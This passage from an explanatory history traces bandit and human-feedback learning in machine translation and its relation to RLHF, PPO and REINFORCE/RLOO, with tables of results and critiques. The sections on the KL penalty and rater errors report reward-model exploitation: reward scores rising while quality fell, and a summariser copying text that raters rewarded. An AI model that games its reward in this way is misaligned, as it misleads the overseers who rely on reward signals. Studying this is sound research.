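The researchers tested the reward models on 1,314 other TED translations by calculating the rank correlation between the predicted rewards and TER, the number of edits per reference word. Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the translations. A lower TER is better, so a useful reward model should have a clearly negative correlation, ideally near −1.

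| Training data for the reward model | Scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ratings of the same translations | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Students' ratings | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Ratings of the most consistent students only | −0.23 | −0.13 |

All these correlations are weak. The model trained on students' scores accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the ranking by TER, and the one trained on pairs for less than 2 per cent. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised peculiarities of the small training set.

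The test also measures only indirectly how well a model can learn human ratings, which is what the study set out to find. TER compares a translation with a single reference and is closely related to BLEU, which had supplied the auxiliary scores. A reward model could predict the students' ratings well and still correlate weakly with TER. A more direct test would have been to hold back some of the students' ratings and predict those.

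Dropping inconsistent students nearly doubled the agreement on the scale but hardly changed the predictions. The averaging of the ratings can explain this. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of an average of m raters from the reliability α of one:

m α / (1 + (m − 1) α)

The formula gives 0.86 for all sixteen students on the scale, whose alpha was 0.28, and 0.89 for the eight consistent ones, whose alpha was 0.51. The filter made individual ratings much more reliable but halved their number, so the averages the reward model learned from were about as reliable as before. For the pairs, the formula gives 0.81 for all fourteen students and 0.76 for the five kept after filtering, so filtering probably made the training data slightly worse. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, which is only roughly true, and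 doesn't account for errors they share. But it shows why ratings that individually fall below the usual reliability cut-offs can still be useful when enough people rate each translation.

### Training the translation system

The researchers then adapted the general system to TED talks in two ways. The first used the ratings directly, applying the off-policy reweighting method from the eBay experiments to raise the probability of each of the 800 logged translations in proportion to its average rating.

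In the second, the system sampled five translations of each TED sentence, a reward model scored all of them, and the system learned from the scores after subtracting the running average. This is no longer strictly bandit learning, because the learner receives several scores per sentence, but the extra scores require only computing time. The TED training set has 153,000 sentences, so one pass with five samples each would use 765,000 scores.

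The samples had to resemble the reward model's training data, which contained only translations that competent systems ranked highly. The eBay reward model, trained in a similar way, had given high scores to badly broken titles. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore set the sampling temperature to 0.5, which makes the system choose its most likely words more often. A choice between two words at 60 and 40 per cent becomes one at 69 and 31 per cent, and the effect multiplies over a whole sentence, so strange translations become very rare.

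A low temperature also reduces exploration. The researchers found that temperature and learning rate were the two most critical settings, but they did not publish results for other temperatures. The low temperature may have helped for another reason, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer later found that making sampling less random improved learning even when rewards were computed directly from reference translations.

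The table gives BLEU scores on 6,750 TED sentences. In the "simulated" column, a program using references took the place of the students.

| Training | Simulated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| None (general system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 800 logged ratings, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model from pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model from scores | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Reward model from scores, consistent students only | – | 28.1 |
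| Unlimited simulated scores, no reward model | 32.5 | – |
| TED references | 34.3 | – |

Training with the reward model learned from students' scores improved the translation system by 1.1 points, about 15 per cent of the gain from training on reference translations. Results varied little across three runs of each reward-model experiment. With unlimited simulated scores, the system achieved three quarters of the gain from references, so the learning algorithm could do much more with a better reward.

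Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that reliable ratings make better reward models, which in turn make better translation systems. Their own comparisons give this conclusion little support. Keeping only the consistent students did not improve the translation system. Training on scores also beat training on pairs by about as much with simulated ratings (0.4 points) as with real ones (0.3 points). No students took part in the simulation, so their reliability can't explain the difference there. More likely causes are the method of training from pairs and the amount of information in the data, as the scores gave the reward model 800 targets and the pairs gave it only 400. The simulated preferences were also weak because they came from the same exponential formula as the Bradley-Terry model, applied to BLEU scores between 0 and 1. Under that formula, a perfect translation beat a worthless one with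 a probability of only 0.73.

Kreutzer wrote in her thesis that the general relation between reliability and improvement "remains open". Researchers who later trained language models mostly chose pairwise comparisons, although this study favored scales.

### Whether 800 translations were enough

The researchers stressed that 800 translations are very little data for machine translation, but the human effort was larger than that number suggests. Sixteen students gave 1,000 ratings each, including repeats. At ten seconds per rating, that would take about 44 hours in total, and reading a thirty-word German sentence and its translation probably takes longer than ten seconds. The 400 source sentences contain about 12,000 words, so a professional who translates 2,000 to 3,000 words a day could write reference translations for all of them in about a week. The study did not test what the system would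 have learned from such references.

The small gain from using the ratings directly may not have come from the ratings. Half of the logged translations came from the system already trained on TED references, so raising their probability teaches the general system to imitate a better one. The same thing had happened at eBay, where training on randomly chosen titles worked about as well as training on five-star ones. The Heidelberg researchers reported no comparable test, such as giving every translation the same rating. A company that needs ratings because it has no references could not train that better system.

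The auxiliary data raises a larger doubt about the gain of 1.1 points. Most of the reward model's training data was BLEU scores, which Kreutzer writes were meant partly to keep the model in line with the final BLEU evaluation. A reward model trained on the auxiliary data alone might therefore have raised BLEU too, but neither the 2018 study nor her thesis reports one. Without it, the near-identical results for students and simulation could mean either that the students' ratings were almost as useful as clean scores or that neither kind mattered much beside the 90,000 other examples. The difference between the reward models doesn't settle which, since the researchers also converted the auxiliary data to pairs.

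The ratings probably contributed something to the gain, because the auxiliary examples were not TED talks and the 800 rated translations were the reward model's only information about how TED talks should sound in English. But the study doesn't show whether they contributed most of the gain or a small part of it. In the 2020 overview, the study's researchers wrote that the bias a reward model introduces and the noise it removes were both "yet to be quantified".

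The researchers measured the gain as agreement with reference translations, using BLEU and two similar metrics, METEOR and BEER, and all three rose. They also used sentences with references to choose the settings of the reward model and the translation system. The thirty students never saw translations by the system trained on their ratings. Kreutzer acknowledged in her thesis that human raters should ideally evaluate such a system at the end, but explained that this would have cost too much for so many systems.

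## 2018 to 2021: marked phrases, corrections and the cost of feedback

A learning algorithm cannot tell which words to change from a single score for a whole sentence. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at eBay and Heidelberg University tried to get more information from each judgment by using marks on single words or phrases, or by having people correct the translation. Correcting took people about five times as long as marking, but systems trained on either kind of feedback improved by similar amounts.

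### One sentence, three signals

Scores, marks and corrections all fit the same objective. For a translation y of a source sentence x, training increases

Σ_t δ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where δ_t is the weight of the word at position t. With a score, every word has the same weight, the reward minus the running average. With marks, each word has its own. Petrushkov and colleagues gave a weight of 1 to words marked as correct and 0 to all others. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, got slightly better results with 0.5 for correct words and −0.5 for wrong ones. With a correction, the corrected translation replaces y and every word has a weight of 1, as in ordinary training on a reference.

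Suppose the system translates the German headline as "heavy storm over the capital". The translation scores 0.53, and the running average is 0.40. After "heavy", the network has only three options: "storm", with a probability of 0.60, and "thunderstorm" and "rain", with 0.20 each. The step size is 1.

| Signal | Weight of "storm" | Weight of the other four words | New probability of "storm" | of "thunderstorm" | of "rain" |
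|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Marks, 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Marks, 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Correction | none ("thunderstorm" gets 1) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Training on the score makes the mistake, "storm", slightly more likely, along with the four good words. Marks that give good words a weight of 1 and "storm" a weight of 0 reinforce only the good words. A negative weight makes "storm" less likely, but "rain" gains as much as "thunderstorm", because only the correction supplies the right word.

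Marking an error also leaves the wrong word in the context for the words that follow. The network learns to write "over the capital" after "heavy storm", whereas a correction trains it to write that phrase after "heavy thunderstorm".

### Learning from highlighted phrases

eBay's star ratings had been too noisy to learn from. Petrushkov and colleagues proposed that customers highlight a correct phrase instead, which they expected to be more intuitive than choosing a number of stars and to depend less on each customer's expectations. They knew of no data of this kind, so a program made the marks by comparing each translation with a hidden reference. One version marked every word that also occurred in the reference. The other marked only the longest run of words that the two had in common. In the headline this is "over the capital", so "heavy" gets no mark although it is correct.

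The researchers trained one network on 2.7 million general English–Spanish sentence pairs and another on 1.8 million German–English ones. The first network then translated 1.5 million new e-commerce sentences, and the second translated 800,000 new sentences for a news task. Each network translated its sentences once and trained on these translations for ten passes.

| Training on the new material | German to English, BLEU | English to Spanish, BLEU |
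|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Weighted by sentence BLEU | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| Kept only if over a third of the words were correct | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| All matching words marked | 32.2 | 37.9 |
| Longest matching phrase marked | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| References | 34.3 | 42.6 |

Marked phrases beat the best sentence-level signal by 0.7 points for German and 2.6 for Spanish. The comparison probably favours phrases somewhat. The sentence weights were never negative and the researchers don't mention subtracting an average, so a poor score never made a translation less likely. Almost half of the 6.1-point Spanish gain came from training on the system's own output without feedback.

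Marks on some sentences can help a system translate others, as in one example from the news material. The reference translations used "over" for the German word *vorüber* in nine sentences, and the starting system got it right in three. The program marked phrases such as "is over" in those three. After training, the system correctly translated *Die Krise ist vorüber* as "The crisis is over", while the system trained without feedback wrote "The crisis is above all". Lawrence and colleagues had suggested that this kind of variation between sentences could replace exploration, and here the marks identified the sentences where the starting system had happened to choose the right word.

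Simulated marks contain no mistakes, so the researchers added errors to them. Leaving out a quarter of the marked words changed BLEU by at most 0.1. Wrong marks did more damage. With 10 per cent of the marks on incorrect words, BLEU fell by 0.3 points for German and 0.7 for Spanish, and with 50 per cent the marks no longer helped.

Customers might well make more mistakes than that. Petrushkov and colleagues expected most customers to know only the language of the translation and to spot errors with the help of a picture or general knowledge. A reader without German would highlight all of "heavy thunderstorm over the harbour". The simulation could not show how often this would happen, because the program had the reference translation.

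### Marking against correcting

The 2020 Heidelberg study was the first to train a system on marks made by people. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, and paid each €100. Each worked on German machine translations of 300 English sentences from TED talks. They marked the wrong words in 100 translations, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for the rest.

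Correcting a sentence took 42 seconds longer than marking it, after accounting for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths. It also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. The study concludes that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort, but its figures show a fivefold difference in time and a twentyfold difference in clicks and keystrokes.

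Both methods produced errors. Annotators who corrected translations often changed more than they needed to. For "It was a thick forest", the system wrote *Es war ein dicker Wald*, with an adjective that suits a thick book better than a forest. The annotator fixed the adjective but also replaced the harmless *Es war* ("it was") with the wordier *Es handelte sich um*. Annotators also missed some mistakes, such as "Caboano" for the software name "cadnano". Those who marked errors could not flag a missing word, such as an omitted "ordinarily", because there was nothing to click on.

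Annotators agreed less when marking (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20) than when correcting (0.54). Both values are based only on the share of words each person marked or changed in a sentence, so two annotators who marked different words could still count as agreeing.

The researchers then continued training an English-to-German system on about 1,040 sentences of each kind. METEOR, in the last column, is another automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference.

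| Training data | TER (lower is better) | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks, 1 and 0 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Marks, 0.5 and −0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| One weight per sentence, from corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One weight per sentence, from marks | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |

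Training on marks and training on corrections gave the same TER and BLEU. Training on one fifth of the corrections, which took roughly as much work as all the marks, improved both scores less. Random marks reduced TER by 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for real marks, so a good part of the gain did not depend on where the annotators had clicked.

The last two rows weaken the case for word-level feedback. When the researchers replaced the marks with a single weight per sentence, BLEU fell by only 0.1. Perhaps about a thousand sentences are too few for the position of each mark to matter, or perhaps marking is mainly a careful way of scoring a sentence. (As printed, the weight is the share of words that annotators marked or corrected. This would favour the worst translations, so the researchers probably used a different formula.)

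Unlike the earlier Heidelberg study with thirty students, this one had people judge the trained systems. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each trained system with the starting system's. They preferred the system trained on marks in 43.0 per cent of cases and the starting system in 36.4 per cent. For corrections, the figures were 49.1 and 34.7 per cent. The gain from marks is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

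A later pilot study, *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), used marks to prompt a language model to correct its own translations. The model left its translations unchanged when told to correct the errors in them. With the errors marked in its instructions, it made twice as many edits to the marked words, and human evaluators judged nearly 70 per cent of these edits correct.

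### Getting more from a correction

Ordinary training on a correction ignores the words that the editor removed. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work from Heidelberg that gave those words a negative weight. The paper's own method pairs each correction with the machine translation it replaced and treats the correction as better. Nobody has to compare the two, which avoids the unreliable choices that students had made between similar translations. However, an unnecessary edit still counts as a preference for the corrected version.

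The researchers trained a language model on 7,000 English–German corrections, first using the corrected translations as references and then pairing each with the original translation. The model's score on an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 100 rose from 97.01 after the first stage to 97.57 after the second. For English–Russian, the score rose from 93.55 to 94.76.

Corrections also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's localisation service handles millions of text segments a month and cannot afford new corrections for each new model. Its existing corrections were made to an older system's output, and the current model already translates better than most of them, except in matters such as house style. Training on pairs of uncorrected and corrected translations with a standard method brought no improvement. The researchers' own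 method lowers the probability of both old translations, the uncorrected one more, while protecting the current model's output and limiting the change at each word. The share of English–Hindi segments that passed all seven quality checks rose by 13.8 percentage points according to professional translators, although accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

### Choosing feedback by its cost

A system could also mix several kinds of feedback. Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trained a second network, the regulator, to select one for each sentence: a correction, marks, self-training (training on the system's own translation), or nothing. The regulator's reward was

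r = Δ / (c + 1)

where Δ is the change in BLEU on a validation set after the update, and c is the cost of the feedback. A program simulated both the feedback and its cost from references. A correction cost one unit per character changed, marks cost one per word clicked, and the other two options were free.

In the researchers' examples, correcting one sentence cost 59 units and marking another cost 9. For the same improvement in BLEU, self-training would therefore earn 60 times the reward of that correction and ten times that of the marks. The regulator mostly chose self-training when its options were corrections, marks and self-training, but mostly did nothing when that was also an option. The table gives results for a German-to-English system adapted to TED talks, with the cost up to its best validation score.

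| Feedback | Test BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.84 | – |
| Corrections only | 25.60 | 417,000 |
| Marks only | 25.10 | 32,000 |
| Self-training only | 25.33 | 0 |
| Regulator: corrections or marks | 25.27 | 88,000 |
| Regulator: corrections, marks or self-training | 25.23 | 18,000 |
| Regulator: all four options | 25.23 | 68,000 |

The regulator that used the least human effort kept about half the gain from corrections with less than a twentieth of the effort. But self-training alone needed no human effort and did at least as well, so these results don't show that the human feedback in the mixture was worth collecting. Kreutzer and Riezler recommended self-training as a low-effort way to adapt a system. It worked well only when the starting system had produced all the translations beforehand, which may be why Kiegeland and Kreutzer later saw no gain from training on a system's own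 output.

The regulator did better on literary books, where it selected feedback without further training. Choosing between corrections and marks gave 15.00 BLEU, against 14.87 for corrections alone and 14.73 for self-training. It also beat the common approach of requesting corrections only for the sentences where the system is least certain.

The regulator's choices seemed to depend little on the sentence. They resembled those of a simple rule that takes the option with the best average reward three quarters of the time and otherwise picks another at random. One reason is that the researchers measured Δ for batches of 32 sentences, so the regulator could not learn which sentence had benefited from a correction. Measuring Δ also requires reference translations. The researchers suggested that people could assess the system instead, but assessing it after every batch would probably cost more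 than the feedback itself.

### The 2020 overview and a parallel case

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence summarized the group's experience in their 2020 overview of offline learning. To show what can go wrong when a system learns directly from live users, Kreutzer and colleagues cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse in 2016 after users provoked it.

For logs that hold only the old system's top choices, the overview recommends reweighting, subtracting an average, and using a reward model, all of which the group had tried in translation. It also mentions safe exploration methods from other fields, which might let a company try alternative outputs without showing users bad ones. Its main evidence that systems can learn from human feedback in such deterministic logs comes from a different task, turning questions into database queries.

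In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) trained a network to translate questions about places, such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?", into queries for the map database OpenStreetMap. Few people can write these queries, and checking the answer to this one would mean counting 951 hotels in the database. A program converted each query into short statements giving details such as the town, the kind of place and the type of question, and users marked each statement as right or wrong. If the query asked for restaurants instead of hotels, the user would mark only that statement wrong. The corresponding part of the query then got a weight of 0, and the rest got 1.

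Nine users judged 995 queries, taking an average of 16.4 seconds per query. The table shows how much the F1 score, a measure of correct answers out of 100, rose from 57.45 with their feedback and with simulated feedback on all 22,765 logged questions.

| Training on the log | Users' feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct queries as references | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| One reward per query | +0.59 | +4.35 |
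| One reward per query, reweighted | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| One reward per statement or word | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| One reward per statement or word, reweighted | +0.99 | +6.96 |

Detailed rewards clearly helped in the simulation because the network could learn from the correct parts of faulty queries. With users' feedback, the best method significantly beat both the starting system and training on fully correct queries, but it did not significantly beat the simpler methods that used one reward per query. Reweighting helped only when combined with detailed rewards, so the users' data is weak evidence for it.

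Translation is also a harder case because a sentence has many acceptable translations, whereas a user can say with some confidence whether a question was about hotels. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, suggested building the form into the live service. When a user rejected a statement, the service would show the highest-ranked query that did not include it, so the user would get a better answer in return for the feedback.

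For human judgments, the overview relies on the 2018 study with students. It favours ratings on a scale, but notes that discarding unreliable ratings leaves less data to learn from. Kreutzer and colleagues suggested that few researchers had compared different kinds of human feedback because many reinforcement learning test environments have a fixed reward.

They also argued that researchers may need to study user interfaces, because the interface affects the rewards. In the marking study, for example, Kreutzer and colleagues found that annotators left 26 per cent of translations untouched when they could only mark errors, but 0.3 per cent when they could rewrite the text.

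## 2017 to 2026: reward models and user ratings in language model training

In 2018 the Heidelberg group fitted a reward model to students' ratings and used it to improve a trained translation system with a policy gradient method. From 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the same steps to language models, using far more human judgments. This procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train chat assistants. The translation work influenced RLHF less than their similarity suggests. The two groups also disagreed about whether people should score outputs or compare them.

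### The same steps with more judgments

Both groups drew on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned from the model's rewards while people kept judging new clips.

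Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The model learned to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. People picked the best of four outputs. After 5,000 judgments per style, people preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original model in 88 per cent of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description.

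*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on Reddit posts and used larger models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the approach to general requests, turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The table compares these projects with the Heidelberg study.

| Project | Human judgment | Number | New judgments during training | Algorithm | What kept the model near its start |
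|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and simulated robots, 2017 | Better of two clips | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Yes | Policy gradient | Nothing (the agents started untrained) |
| Heidelberg translation study, 2018 | Score from 1 to 5, or better of two | 16,000 scores of 800 translations, or 7,000 choices | No | REINFORCE | Low sampling temperature |
| Text style and summaries, 2019 | Best of four | 5,000 per style, 60,000 per summary task | Tested both ways | PPO | Penalty for drifting |
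| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Better of two | 64,832 | Yes, in batches | PPO | Penalty for drifting |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of several answers | About 33,000 prompts | For a small part of the data | PPO | Penalty for drifting |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy gradient method. Like the Maryland translation system, it has a critic that predicts the reward at each word. It also limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities.

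The Heidelberg reward model was a new network, so the researchers had to add 90,000 automatically scored translations to its training data. OpenAI's reward models started as copies of a language model, which already represented much of what distinguishes good text from bad. Stiennon and colleagues still found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, doubling the number raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices by only about 1.1 percentage points.

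At Heidelberg, all sixteen students scored every translation, whereas usually only one person judged each comparison of Reddit summaries, because the researchers preferred to cover more summaries. When several people had judged the same pair, the majority choice of three agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a single person.

Learning from ratings beat learning from references on Reddit summaries, although Sokolov and colleagues had warned against expecting this. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgments to the reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. For a model about ten times as large that had learned only from references, the figure was 43 per cent. The references were summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, and many were poor. The translation experiments, in contrast,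 measured success by similarity to professional references, which favours a system trained on them.

The comparison does not show that judgments were a better use of money than written summaries. Collecting the judgments took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to put equal effort into writing high-quality summaries.

### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data, as the eBay experiment had shown. The Heidelberg group reduced this risk by sampling at a low temperature, which restricted the translations that the system tried but did nothing to pull its probabilities back if they drifted. OpenAI changed the reward itself:

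R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The second term, averaged over the model's outputs, is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the distribution that maximises this reward is proportional to p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β), so for a given reward, an output's new probability is proportional to its starting probability. The table applies this formula to the three headline translations, using the starting probabilities and sentence BLEU rewards from earlier sections.

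| Translation | Reward | Starting probability | Best probability, β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy storm over the capital | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| heavy thunderstorm over the capital | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| violent storm above the capital | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Suppose a garbled headline has a starting probability of one in a billion and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 3. Its probability under the optimal system is still only about one in six million with β = 0.5, but about 70 per cent with β = 0.1. The penalty therefore protects the system only if β is large enough relative to the reward model's mistakes.

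Without any penalty, GPT-2 produced strings such as "easily easily easily". A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the continuations people liked least while staying close to natural language. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only sexually explicit text in fluent English.

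Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, people liked them less while the reward model's scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Human raters can also reward the wrong thing. The 2019 summariser copied whole sentences from the source text 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent of the time on news. Raters preferred its Reddit summaries to the references in 96 per cent of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

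### What the papers credit

The clearest example of translation research borrowing from work on games is the pairwise loss that Kreutzer and colleagues used in 2018, for which they cite Christiano and colleagues. They present their work as different because they collected all the ratings in a log beforehand.

There is little evidence of influence in the other direction. Ziegler and colleagues list the Heidelberg reliability study among experiments that used human evaluations as rewards, and mention the Maryland work for its models of imperfect raters. They do not attribute their method to either, and say they took the comparisons from Christiano and colleagues and the penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue.

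In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues cited the eBay experiment as an example of learning from human feedback in translation, and Lawrence and Riezler's map questions as an example in another field. They listed the Maryland paper under automatic metrics, which is accurate because its raters were simulated, but they listed Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system under human feedback, although its reward was BLEU. They did not cite the Heidelberg reliability study, whose steps most resembled theirs. They described their method as continuing the 2019 work and a 2019 study in which Florian Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward model to ratings of 2,500 news summaries.

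The OpenAI researchers therefore knew about bandit translation, but they cited it as related work. Shared sources, such as REINFORCE, the Bradley-Terry model and Christiano and colleagues' reward model, explain the common steps better than one group copying the other would.

### Scores or comparisons

Kreutzer and colleagues objected in 2020 that researchers had promoted pairwise comparisons for summaries and language models although "the reliability of the signal has not been evaluated", citing the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers in the table above. The objection was too strong, because both OpenAI language papers reported how often people agreed. But neither paper checked whether raters agreed with their own earlier answers or collected both scores and pairwise comparisons for the same outputs, as the Heidelberg study had.

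The following table converts OpenAI's percentages with the kappa formula from the eBay section, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Who judged | Options | Agreement | By chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters, cheerful style, 2019 | 4 | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Paid raters, Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Researchers, Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
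| Paid raters, Reddit summaries, 2020 | 2 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Researchers, Reddit summaries, 2020 | 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

The Heidelberg students, who had two sentences of instructions, reached an alpha of 0.24 on pairs and 0.28 on standardised scores. The agreement figures are only roughly comparable, since choosing among four is harder than choosing between two, and the 2020 percentages leave out cases where someone had no preference. But they suggest that the rating format matters less than how well people understand the task. In 2019 the researchers agreed with each other far more than the paid raters did on the same questions. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, a paid training round, a chat room for questions and regular feedback, and the raters then agreed with each other about as often as the researchers did.

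Scores can also be consistent, as the alpha of 0.79 in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* showed.

OpenAI had practical reasons for choosing comparisons. An early version of the 2019 project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and Ziegler and colleagues describe several problems with them:

- Two good raters often used the scale differently, so the ratings needed standardising.
- Many ratings fell on the same few values, such as 7 and 8. Someone who always answered 7 could pass the checks meant to catch careless work.
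- Raters changed their standards as the model improved. If people give a typical output a 7 both before and after training, the reward model learns that nothing has changed.

These problems hardly arose at Heidelberg, where the students all rated the same translations and the system did not change during the rating. A company that employs many raters over months, each judging different outputs, cannot standardise their ratings so easily. The Heidelberg group claimed that scores can be corrected for a rater's strictness and that they reflect a fixed standard of quality. Both advantages depend on conditions that large projects seldom meet.

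OpenAI's evidence for comparisons was also limited. Ziegler and colleagues mention early experiments in which people struggled to give consistent scores, and tests with simulated judgments in which comparisons were "almost as useful" as scores. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 study of how to evaluate chatbots. None of this work tested whether scores or comparisons from real people train a better reward model.

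The Heidelberg group also found that dropping inconsistent student raters barely improved the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help, and that low-confidence judgments were still worth including.

### REINFORCE returns

OpenAI's choice of PPO made it the usual algorithm for RLHF. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, including Julia Kreutzer, by then at Cohere For AI, argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that most of PPO's machinery is unnecessary for language models. They credit the 2017 Heidelberg and Maryland papers with treating a whole output as a single action in a bandit problem. They also note that a reward arrives only when the output is complete, so a critic that judges unfinished text has no real reward to predict. The credit fits the Heidelberg method better, since Maryland's algorithm used a critic for each word.

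PPO was designed for agents that start with random behaviour, whose updates can be large and erratic. A language model is already trained when reinforcement learning begins, and it concentrates its probability on a few words at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether language models need PPO's safeguards by removing parts of the algorithm. The limit on the size of updates took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and training went slightly better without it. Relying more on the critic's predictions and less on the actual reward made the results steadily worse.

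They then tested REINFORCE with a running average, as Kreutzer had used it in 2017, and a version called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO samples k outputs for each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the others:

(1/k) Σ_i [ R(y_i) − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(y_j) ] ∇log p_θ(y_i | x)

This solves two problems from the translation work. The running average penalized good translations of hard sentences, and the level of rewards learned from comparisons was arbitrary. The table shows the three headline translations with their usual rewards, then with every reward lowered by 1. The running average is 0.31.

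| Translation | Reward | Minus running average | RLOO | Lowered reward | Minus running average | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy storm over the capital | 0.16 | −0.15 | −0.36 | −0.84 | −1.15 | −0.36 |
| heavy thunderstorm over the capital | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.31 | 0.90 |
| violent storm above the capital | 0.04 | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.96 | −1.27 | −0.54 |

After the shift, subtracting the running average makes even the correct translation less likely. RLOO gives the same result in both cases. The Heidelberg group sampled five translations per sentence in 2018 and could have used RLOO's baseline, but they subtracted an average over all sentences. This may be one reason their reward model trained on pairs helped less than the one trained on scores.

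Ahmadian and colleagues compared the algorithms on Reddit summaries and on conversations that test whether a model is helpful and harmless. They started from the language models Pythia and Llama, each with about 7 billion parameters, and measured how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answer better than a reference answer.

| Algorithm | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) |
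|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other.

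The results clearly favour RLOO. They favour plain REINFORCE less clearly, because DPO beat it on both sets of conversations. The size of the gap between these two methods and PPO is doubtful, because PPO may have been badly tuned on the Llama conversations, where its answers averaged 16.5 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 47 to 61 for REINFORCE and RLOO. The researchers did not ask people to judge the answers, and did not test how long each algorithm can train before it starts to exploit the reward model.

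Ahmadian and colleagues tested noisy rewards, as the Maryland group had in 2017, by adding random numbers to the reward model's scores. RLOO's results worsened less than those of RAFT, a method that trains only on the highest-scoring sample as if it were a reference. Because RAFT keeps only one sample per prompt, a single wrong score can change what the model learns. Ahmadian and colleagues trace RAFT's approach to the bandit-to-supervised conversion in the eBay experiment.

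### One judgment for one answer

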